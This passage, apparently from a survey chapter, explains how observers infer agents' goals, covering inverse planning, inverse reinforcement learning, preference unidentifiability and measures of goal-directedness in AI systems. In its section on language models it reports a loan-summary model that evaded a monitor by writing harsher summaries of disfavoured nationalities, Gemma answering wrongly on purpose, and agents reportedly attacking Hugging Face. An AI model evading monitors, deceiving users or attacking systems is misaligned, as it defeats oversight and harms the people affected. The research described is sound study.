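An example with two lights illustrates how complexity works. Suppose each light is independently on half the time, and an agent presses a button only when exactly one is on. Seeing one light doesn't help an observer predict whether the agent will press the button, but an observer who sees both can predict this with certainty.

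No single feature is enough. An agent that throws a die to choose among six actions has the greatest possible conflict, log₂ 6 or about 2.58 bits, but that doesn't make its choice intentional. Its memory and complexity are both zero, since neither its past actions nor its surroundings help anyone predict the next throw. (By the formula it also passes on endogeny, although Pandžić and colleagues expect a random agent to score low there.)

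Even the five together do not seem to be enough. Imagine a box that either presses a button or doesn't, once a second. It can detect the same two lights, and a buzzer that sounds about once in 1,000 seconds. Each second it throws a die. On a 1, 2 or 3 it repeats its last action. On a 4 or 5 it presses if exactly one light is on. On a 6 it tosses a coin. When the buzzer sounds, it ignores these rules and presses only if the die shows a 6. Its scores are roughly:

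| measure | the box's score |
|---|---|
| conflict | 0.92 bits out of a possible 1 |
| control | 1.6 bits whenever it presses despite the buzzer |
| memory | 0.19 bits |
| endogeny | less than 0.001 bits from any single cue |
| complexity | 0.08 bits |

The box has all five features, but it isn't trying to do anything. Pandžić and colleagues treat intentional action as a matter of degree and set no thresholds, so they could reply that the box scores too low on some of the features. But a builder could raise those scores by giving the box more lights and more actions to choose from, without giving it an aim.

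The measures can also miss intentional actions. A driver who stops at a red light does so on purpose, but she scores low on both conflict and endogeny because the light alone predicts almost perfectly what she will do.

Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested their account on data. They predict that model-based learners will score highest on memory, endogeny and complexity, followed by model-free learners, with reflexes and random agents lowest. If they are right, the measures could still help identify systems worth studying more closely, especially when nobody can experiment on those systems.

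The five scores could not show what a system intends, though. Pandžić and colleagues say that their definitions are largely neutral about the content of goals. If Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber flew the same route on the same nights and dropped the same bombs, they would get the same scores. To tell them apart, an observer would have to find out what each would do if the enemy evacuated the school. Strategic Bomber would fly anyway, and Terror Bomber would look for another target.

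## Inferring which goal lies behind an action

An observer trying to find out whether each bomber intended the children's deaths already had a specific outcome in mind. Often the observer starts without one. A stranger running down the street might be late for a train, chasing a dog or training for a race. People guess such goals quickly and tend to agree on them. Psychologists have studied how people do this, and computer scientists have written algorithms that infer goals in much the same way.

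### Infants and efficient paths

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a wall to reach a large circle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, and then took the wall away. The small circle now either made the same jump or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so the result suggests that they expected the small circle to take the shortest available route to the large one.

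Infants might just find a jump over empty space odd. To check this, the researchers began by showing other infants the same jump with the wall placed where it blocked nothing. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test.

*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) argues that infants first explain actions by goals alone, and only later add beliefs and desires. On this view, a one-year-old could expect a circle to take an efficient path to its goal without supposing that the circle wants to get there.

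With the same expectation, someone who knows the goal and sees the wall can predict the jump, and someone who sees the wall and the jump can infer the goal.

### Planning run backwards

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) modelled this inference mathematically and compared the model's results with adults' judgements. Participants watched an agent move through a simple maze with several marked places, and judged how likely each was to be its goal. Assuming that the agent planned its route more or less rationally, the model worked backwards from the route to the goal.

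The model's predictions matched people's judgements closely, but only with the right assumption about what kind of goals the agent could have. A version that assumed the agent kept one goal throughout did poorly when agents changed direction. If an agent walked halfway to one corner and then turned towards another, this version still counted all the early steps as evidence against the second corner, whereas people changed their minds almost at once. A version that allowed the goal to change did much better. In another experiment, where agents seemed to pass through a particular place on the way, the best version allowed for intermediate goals. Baker and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple displays like these.

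The working backwards relies on Bayes' rule:

P(goal given action) = P(action given goal) × P(goal) / P(action).

P(goal) is the **prior**, the probability the observer gave to the goal before seeing the action. The left side is the **posterior**, the probability afterwards. To use the rule, the observer also needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each action for an agent with a given goal. The usual one is

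P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by the total. The **rationality parameter** β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more often.

Suppose the mouse now has cheese on its left and water on its right, and always gets whatever it moves towards. What it wants is worth 1 and the other thing is worth 0. If it wants the cheese, its chance of moving left is

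exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1),

because exp(0) = 1. With β = 1.39, exp(β) is about 4 and the chance is 4/5, or 0.8. If it wants the water instead, the chance is 0.2, and if it is indifferent, 0.5. An observer who considers these three hypotheses equally likely then sees the mouse move left three times:

| hypothesis | prior | chance of one move left | chance of three moves left | posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
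| wants cheese | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.79 |
| wants water | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| indifferent | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.19 |

The priors are equal, so each posterior is the probability of three moves to the left under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of all three probabilities, 0.645. Three such moves nearly rule out that the mouse wants water, but they leave roughly a one in five chance that it doesn't care.

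The formula can also reproduce what the infants expected. Suppose the small circle loses 1 unit of utility with every step, the straight path takes four steps and the jump takes six. With no wall and β = 1, the jump is exp(−2), or about 0.14, times as likely as the straight path, which gives it a probability of about 0.12. When a wall blocks the straight path, the jump is no longer surprising. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used a model of this general kind to account for several inferences that infants make.

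### Why β matters

A wrong value of β can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the mouse moves left eight times out of ten. With β = 1.39, the observer assigns a probability of about 0.87 to the mouse wanting cheese. With β = 5, a mouse that wants cheese would move the wrong way less than once in a hundred choices, so the two moves to the right lower that probability to about 0.04, and the observer concludes that the mouse is almost certainly indifferent.

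The observer also can't infer β from these choices alone, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the utility. The mouse behaves the same way if β is halved and the cheese is worth twice as much to it. The same choices could therefore come from a mouse that wants cheese badly but often makes mistakes, or from one that wants it mildly and chooses carefully. If β is 0, even a mouse that badly wants cheese moves left half the time, as an indifferent mouse does.

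### Inverse reinforcement learning

In machine learning, inferring a goal from behaviour is called **inverse reinforcement learning**. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with an already optimal policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The reward function serves as a utility function, giving each situation a score.

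They had two uses in mind: finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and teaching machines skills that people can demonstrate more easily than describe. An experienced driver would struggle to write down how she weighs speed against comfort and safety, but a program might work it out from her driving.

Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit any given policy. Suppose a mouse comes to a junction, always turns left and then stays in the chamber it reaches. If it is choosing optimally, we can conclude only that the left chamber is worth at least as much to it as the right one. Values of 1 and 0 fit, but so do 1 and 0.99, or 0 and 0. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. If rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, this rule gives the left chamber a value of 1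 and the right chamber 0, even though the mouse's behaviour doesn't show how strongly it prefers the left chamber, or whether it prefers it at all.

Many goals lead to the same actions, so an agent's actions don't identify its goals. People often write as if they did. Korinek and Balwit (2022), for example, hold in *Aligned with Whom* that we can "translate back and forth" between an agent's goals and its actions in a given environment. Only the translation from goals to actions works, apart from ties, and only if we also know what the agent believes and how well it chooses.

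### What moving the cheese can settle

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three reasons why a policy fails to identify one reward function:

- Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does.
- A constant reward makes every policy optimal. An agent to whom everything is worth the same loses nothing by turning left every time.
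- Two different goals may lead to the same policy in the environment where the agent was observed, but to different policies elsewhere.

A mouse that always moves towards cheese on its left might want the cheese or might want to go left. Repeating the same trial won't show which, but putting the cheese on the right will. Amin and Singh showed how much an experimenter can learn from such changes. In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls shows that it does value y. A further maze shows how much, because the agent goes to y instead of x when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

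They then considered an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of squares to find the ones it values most and least. She then finds the value of every other square by offering gambles between those two, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. This takes few environments, because each one can test all the squares together and halve the remaining uncertainty. For a maze with 100 squares and a tolerance of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

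Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only add or remove walls. One square in a 10 × 10 grid was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts was off by more than 5 for some square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible worked well.

Observing behavior in a maze, however it is designed, can't rule out a constant reward, under which the agent is indifferent to every outcome. Amin and Singh treat this as a special case and require an algorithm to find the right goal only for agents that care about something. The observer in the earlier example could gather evidence against indifference only because, under the choice model, an indifferent mouse moves at random. An indifferent mouse that always turned left out of habit would have misled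 her.

### The opposite goal

Amin and Singh assume that the agent chooses optimally. Without some such assumption, a mouse that dislikes cheese could have the same policy as one that likes it. Suppose cheese is worth −1 to the mouse, water is worth 0, and its β is −1.39. A negative β means that the mouse tends to choose the worse option. For the move left, β times the utility is (−1.39) × (−1) = 1.39, so the chance of moving left is 0.8, as it was for the mouse that likes cheese.

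A mouse that likes cheese and a mouse that hates cheese but chooses badly would act alike in every environment anyone could build. If the cheese is on the right, the first usually goes right to get it, and the second usually goes right by mistake, so moving the cheese doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalised this example. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a **planner** p, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing. Their first result is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. If we can assume any kind of irrationality, an agent's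 behaviour places no limit on what its goals might be.

Acting on a wrong guess about a person's goals could do great harm. Suppose a machine is meant to further those goals but has no idea what they are. Whatever it does, there is some possible goal for which its result falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since "it likes cheese and is fairly good at getting it" seems simpler than "it hates cheese and is bad at avoiding it". Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. To turn any explanation into its opposite, a programmer has to make only two changes:

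1. Replace the reward function R with −R.
2. Replace the planner p with one that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then does what p would have done.

The two changes cancel out, so the policy stays the same. If the program for the sensible explanation is 10,000 bits long, the program for the opposite one might be ten or twenty bits longer. That difference is too small for us to choose between them reliably by preferring the shorter program.

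Some useless explanations may even be simpler than the sensible one. One is that the agent wants nothing and simply has this policy. Another is that it gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does, much as in Shah's construction for the twitching robot. Neither needs to be much longer than a description of the policy, and no explanation that reproduces the policy can be much shorter than that.

A sensible explanation of human behaviour has to contain more information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An explanation of what these people really wanted would have to include how much the digits distorted each price, and why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture, partly because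 nobody has precisely defined a "sensible" explanation. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expressed the correct explanation as a single symbol, but they would need to know the correct explanation to choose that language.

### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour, and call these **normative assumptions**. A program would also need normative assumptions to infer goals.

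The weakest useful assumption is that β is positive, meaning that the agent does better than chance at getting what it wants. This rules out the explanation that the mouse hates cheese. Dennett's intentional stance assumes more, since it treats the system as rational, so an interpretationist can say that this explanation was never a serious candidate.

Even with a positive β, the choice model treats every mistake as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a beginner at chess falls for the same four-move checkmate in every game, an observer who relies on the model will gradually come to believe that she wants to lose, because someone making random errors would sometimes avoid the trap. Some researchers have built particular biases into the choice model, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred the bias and the goal together, but this works only for biases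 that somebody has thought to include.

Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. What the beginner says is part of her behaviour too, and a planner that always chose the worst move for her real goal could also make her say the opposite of what she meant. To believe her when she says she wants to win, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

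This result matters less to someone who only wants to predict behavior, such as an engineer asking what a trained system will do next. Either explanation of the mouse works for that purpose, because both give the same prediction in every case. But someone who wants to be kind to the mouse has to decide whether to bring more cheese or take the cheese away. The result is therefore most worrying for proposals to have machines learn what people value by watching them, which was Armstrong and Mindermann's main concern.

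### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Even that engineer faces a limit, because actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict about an agent in conditions where nobody has seen it act. They made the observer's task easier by assuming that the observer knows the agent's utility, that the agent always chooses what it believes is best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it was observed. They call an agent with such beliefs **grounded**.

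Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and only types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure. The AI wants as many patients as possible to recover. In the environment where it was observed, the results are:

| type of patient | blood pressure | recovers with A? | recovers with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no | yes |
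| 2 | poor | no | yes |
| 3 | poor | yes | no |
| 4 | good | yes | yes |
| 5 | poor | no | no |

A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Now suppose a hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how patients of types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. Two world models can therefore agree about everything in the table and disagree about the new patients:

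| situation | recover with A | recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| with the second drug, one model | 20% | 80% |
| with the second drug, the other model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with one model would prescribe B to the new patients and an AI with the other would prescribe A, even though both have the same goal and have behaved the same way so far.

Bellot and colleagues measure the uncertainty by the **preference gap**, here the recovery rate the AI expects from B minus the rate it expects from A. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and the second drug changes nothing for them. B cures both types and A cures only type 4, so together they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the gap. The other 60% could respond in any way. If A cured all of them and B none, the gap would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If B cured all of them and A none, it would be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.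 The gap therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Since it could be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

In this example, the observer can rule out A only if B's advantage among patients in familiar conditions exceeds the share of patients in unfamiliar ones. Suppose types 1 and 4 each made up 40% of patients instead of 20%. B's advantage would be 0.4 and the unfamiliar share 0.2, so the gap would be at least 0.2 and the AI would certainly choose B. For general changes of this kind, Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds are exact, so a better analysis of the same data could not narrow them, though observing the agent in more environments does. If the agent learns that something has changed but nobody knows how, the observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any action.

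Most discussions of alignment concern agents whose goals are uncertain too. Bellot and colleagues considered a version in which the AI has its own definition of recovery, and at least 90% of the patients who recover by the doctors' definition also recover by the AI's. This widens the range for the gap to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the two definitions, the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and past behaviour can't be used to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

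Bellot and colleagues also show that no record of an AI's behaviour could establish that it "intends" to be unfair, or that it believes itself to be even nearly fair. They use a common definition, on which a decision is fair to a person if she would have done just as well from it had she belonged to a different group. Whether an AI believes its decisions are fair in this sense depends on its model of cases that never happened.

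This is consistent with the theorem that a sufficiently general agent's policy reveals its world model, because the theorem assumes that the observer can give the agent one goal after another and see how it responds, as with the robot at the sticky door. The hospital has only records of an agent pursuing one goal under one set of conditions.

### Why language models are harder

An observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use this relationship to explain why it is hard to tell whether a language model is deceiving someone. With animals, observers can usually assume a few basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer beliefs from what the animal does. Smolin and Wilder could infer models' beliefs about their patients because they had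 told the models what was at stake. In general, though, nobody knows which drives a language model has, if any, and its beliefs are uncertain too, so the observer knows only its actions.

Smith and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have wanted to hide its reason from the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about certain people without aiming to hide anything. Both explanations fit the summaries, but Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow.

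The beliefs of language models are also less stable than those of animals or people, since a few words in the prompt can change them. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to play a secret service agent who knows about a security breach. When the President asked about it, Gemini replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always went back to being Gemini. When a prompt instead stated that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say anything else. Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case that false claim was not a lie, whereas its claim that everything was secure may have been fiction.

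A chatbot's actions are also hard to separate from its words. People often catch a liar because his actions contradict his words, as when a man who says he has no money buys a round of drinks. If a model that can only write text makes two contradictory statements, there is no more reason to think it believes one than the other.

Smith and colleagues describe a case in which the model Gemma 3 27B explained its own answer. A user asked it a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help him make a biological weapon, and told it to reply with one letter only. Gemma gave a wrong answer, which looks like an attempt to trick him, but it often added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. It may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction to give a letter. It may also have been trying to deceive him but failed because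 it was too wordy.

Agents that can run programs and send messages give observers more evidence about their goals, because their actions can contradict their statements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed motives to such agents in its August 2026 report on OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face. Smith and colleagues expect studies of agents to avoid some of the conceptual problems, but they warn that behaviour outside a controlled test has more possible explanations.

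Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may explicitly include a plan to mislead someone. Smith and colleagues consider such a plan good evidence of intent to deceive. The absence of a plan is weaker evidence against that intent, because the written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action, and future models may be able to deceive without writing anything down.

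The other main way to get evidence is to change the situation, as the experimenter did by moving the cheese. Researchers could tell the loan model that the monitor was off. If the model had been hiding its reason, it might start to mention nationality, whereas if its harsh summaries were a reflex, they would probably stay the same. But being told this might also make the model suspect a test or take on a different role, so the researchers would need further comparisons, as with the question about C-4.

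## Measuring whether a system has a goal at all

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the system it is applied to has a goal. If a mouse simply follows the left-hand wall of a maze, the method will still return whichever reward function best fits the mouse's path. Several researchers have tried to measure how far a system's behaviour supports that assumption. Most of their measures use only behaviour, but some researchers have recently also looked for goals in the activity inside a neural network.

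### Prediction against chance

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure **maximum entropy goal-directedness**. It is the amount by which an observer's predictions improve if she supposes that a system pursues a given utility function, instead of supposing that it chooses at random. This puts a number on Dennett's intentional stance. The formula amounts to

score = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P_β(action) − log(1/N) ) ].

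- P_β(action) is the probability of the action under the exponential choice model, given the utility function and the rationality parameter β.
- N is the number of available actions, so 1/N is the probability of the action under random choice.
- Σ adds up the system's decisions, and E averages over what the system actually does.

The observer uses whichever β gives the best predictions, because a system can pursue a goal without being good at it. For each level of success, the exponential model gives the least predictable policy (the one with the most entropy), so the observer assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it succeeds.

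For the mouse in the corridor, with its 80% success rate and utilities of +1 and −1, the best β is log 2, or about 0.69. Then exp(β) = 2 and exp(−β) = 0.5, and the model gives a move towards the cheese a probability of

2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8,

which is exactly what the mouse does. The average log-probability of its moves is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Under random choice it is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, an observer could predict every move with certainty. The average log-probability would then be log 1 = 0, and the score would be 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. The same calculation for other mice gives:

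| moves towards the cheese | best β | score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0.69 |

A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time and also scores 0. Its behaviour is perfectly regular, but assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict which way it turns.

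MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure:

- **Scale doesn't matter.** Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged. With β fixed at 1, by contrast, doubling the utilities would raise the average log-probability of a perfect mouse's moves from −0.13 to −0.018. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the observer had written down bigger numbers.
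- **The score has limits.** It is 0 for random choice and never lower. It reaches its maximum, log N added up over all the decisions, when the system always takes the only best action.
- **There is no goal-directedness without influence.** If nothing the system does can affect the utility, the score is 0.

Scores from different tasks are not directly comparable, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Ten two-way choices, for example, allow a score of up to 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than choosing at random, and a longer task can provide more of it.

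The bottom rows of the table follow from the first property. Multiplying the utility function by −1 turns a mouse that seeks cheese into one that avoids it, so a perfect avoider scores as high as a perfect seeker. Equal scores make sense when testing whether the mouse's record with cheese could be due to chance, but they are less helpful to a company that wants to know whether its system prevents accidents or causes them. As a simple remedy, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

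An observer who doesn't know the utility function can try many and keep the highest score. For instance, she might suspect that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that had to cross a small windy grid without falling off a cliff. When they made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for the goal it was optimising fell, because more policies would have done well by luck. But the highest score over all the goals they tried stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its path better than its actual goal did.

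The choice of what to measure matters even more. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese but 0.69 for reaching the left end of the corridor. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's example of the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They propose considering only goals about the results of actions, not the actions themselves.

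### Agents, devices and sparse rewards

A thermostat that always switches its heater correctly also scores 0.69 for the goal of bringing the room to 20°C. This score compares the goal with random choice, which is a weak baseline because nobody expected the thermostat to act at random. A better test is whether the goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour more accurately than a simple mechanical rule would.

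*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, starts from the idea that any physical system can be described as an agent, which pursues goals, or as a device, which responds mechanically to its inputs. Its method finds the goal that best explains the system's actions and the rule from inputs to actions that best fits them, allowing in both cases for an occasional random action. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the two fits into a probability that the system is an agent.

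Suppose a mouse comes to a wall in a maze and can go up or down. It goes up if the cheese is above and down if the cheese is below, and each happens half the time. A rule that depends only on the wall and the mouse's last move can't predict its choice better than a coin toss. The hypothesis that it wants cheese might give each choice a probability of 0.95. Over ten choices, the two hypotheses give the observed behaviour probabilities of

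0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An observer who began with no preference between them would now be more than 99% sure that the mouse is an agent.

However, a device that could also detect smells would predict the mouse's behaviour just as well with the rule "go towards the smell". Whether the mouse counts as an agent therefore depends on which inputs the device may use, and on how heavily the observer penalises complicated goals and complicated rules. *Agents and Devices* acknowledges this, and describes the result as a measure of how much sense it makes, subjectively, to call the system an agent.

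Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for something that would be easier to compute for large networks. They compare three ways of generating policies:

- Pick a policy at random.
- Pick a reward function at random, then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
- Do the same with a **sparse** reward function, which gives almost no reward except in a few situations.

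A policy that does well with sparse rewards usually has to look many steps ahead, so Xu and Rivera count the sparse-reward method as the most goal-directed of the three. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that a more goal-directed method would produce it, divided by the probability that a less goal-directed one would. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives the more goal-directed one a probability of 0.8, the policy scores 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

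Xu and Rivera tried this in 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always choose to stay put. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and passed through states from which they could reach more other states. Xu and Rivera note that earlier theoretical work had linked both features to seeking power.

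Xu and Rivera also trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B language model on maths problems. They scored some copies on every piece of the text and others on only one or ten random pieces. A classifier given the copies' internal activity could tell these groups apart, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. But all the copies were learning to predict solutions to maths problems, so the classifier may have detected how much of each text counted in training rather than whether a model pursues a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed set of right answers for checking such a classifier.

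### Lack of ability and lack of effort

The 80% mouse might get only 0.19 because it doesn't care much about cheese or because it has a poor sense of smell. The measures so far don't separate these explanations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do so by measuring a model's abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate

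GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Suppose several models have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and a random pair of blocks averages 15 cm:

| model | height with full use of its abilities | actual height | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| measures well but carelessly | 17.8 cm | 16.4 cm | 1.4 / 2.8 = 0.5 |
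| measures badly but does its best | 16.4 cm | 16.4 cm | 1.4 / 1.4 = 1 |

The towers are the same height, but only one of the models could have done better.

The real experiments took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single measurement of a 10 cm block is therefore typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of 25 is typically off by only 0.2 cm. There were four tasks:

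- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible two-block tower, after measuring the blocks.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible. With five blocks, there are 15 ways to do this.
- **Plan and execute:** work out the two towers and also build them, one move at a time. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the model's updates sometimes included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
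- **Combined task:** do all of this without being told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the models on each part of the work separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how tall a tower each model could have built by taking the true heights, adding errors like those the model had made when it only had to measure, and picking the two blocks that then looked tallest. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

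Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring was so small that it could be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead with a poor tower anyway.

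The results also show that a model can have an ability without fully using it. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower.

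The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could give up or start again. In the information-gathering task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measured abilities allowed.

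The method assumes that a model makes a full effort when it does one part of the work alone. A model that was equally careless on the separate parts and the whole task would seem less able than it is, and it could score 1 without trying hard at anything. A low score is also ambiguous. Developers may have trained these models to answer briefly and finish quickly, which Everitt and colleagues compare to an animal saving energy while it looks for food. A model that skips measurements might be balancing two goals, or it might have a habit of answering early. Because the prompt supplies the goal, the score can't show whether the model has a goal of its own.

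### Missing cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the behavioural measures break down in simple cases. They imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. They also describe a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that will end up inside a nearby black hole whichever way it goes.

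The mouse scores 0 when the cheese is missing, by MacDermott and colleagues' proof about influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviour there would be equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem for the measure, because all behaviour there provides equally little evidence. The stone also scores 0, because it has only one available action and log 1 = 0. The black hole is less clear, because someone could say that the mouse affects how it gets there. But if both directions have the same utility, the exponential model predicts random choice, and the score is again 0. It could be higher only if the observer supposed that the mouse cared which way it went, which is a different goal.

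A mouse in a grid with no cheese can score 0 for goal-directedness even if it is searching hard for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that a system may be goal-directed even when there is no evidence that it is. An experimenter could get better evidence about the mouse by putting some cheese in the grid.

The proofs do not help with **granularity**, the problem of telling a goal from a more finely specified one. For example, a narrower goal than the one MacDermott and colleagues' agent was optimising better predicted its path on the cliff. Changing the situation can separate some such goals. If the agent started on the other side of the goal region and headed for different squares, the narrow goal would no longer fit. But the experimenter can test only the distinctions she thinks of.

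The proofs also leave open how to handle several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice in a grid with cheese at one end, each able to smell the cheese and see what the other does. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The second mouse can't tell which without knowing how the first decides, and that may depend on what the first expects the second to do. A causal model of the pair then contains a loop, which the standard method does not allow. Game theory has ways to handle such loops, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

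An observer can avoid the loop by treating one mouse's policy as a fixed part of the other's surroundings. The score would then be correct for the mice's current behavior, but it could change as soon as one of them adapted. This is a serious limitation for AI systems that work with people and one another.

Because of these difficulties, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. But once someone has chosen the question, the answer is a matter of fact, as with Abel and colleagues' reference frames. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for the left end of the corridor, whoever does the calculation. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers make their assumptions clear. They would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for features such as persistence,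 without first deciding what the systems' goals are.

### Probing a network for goals and plans

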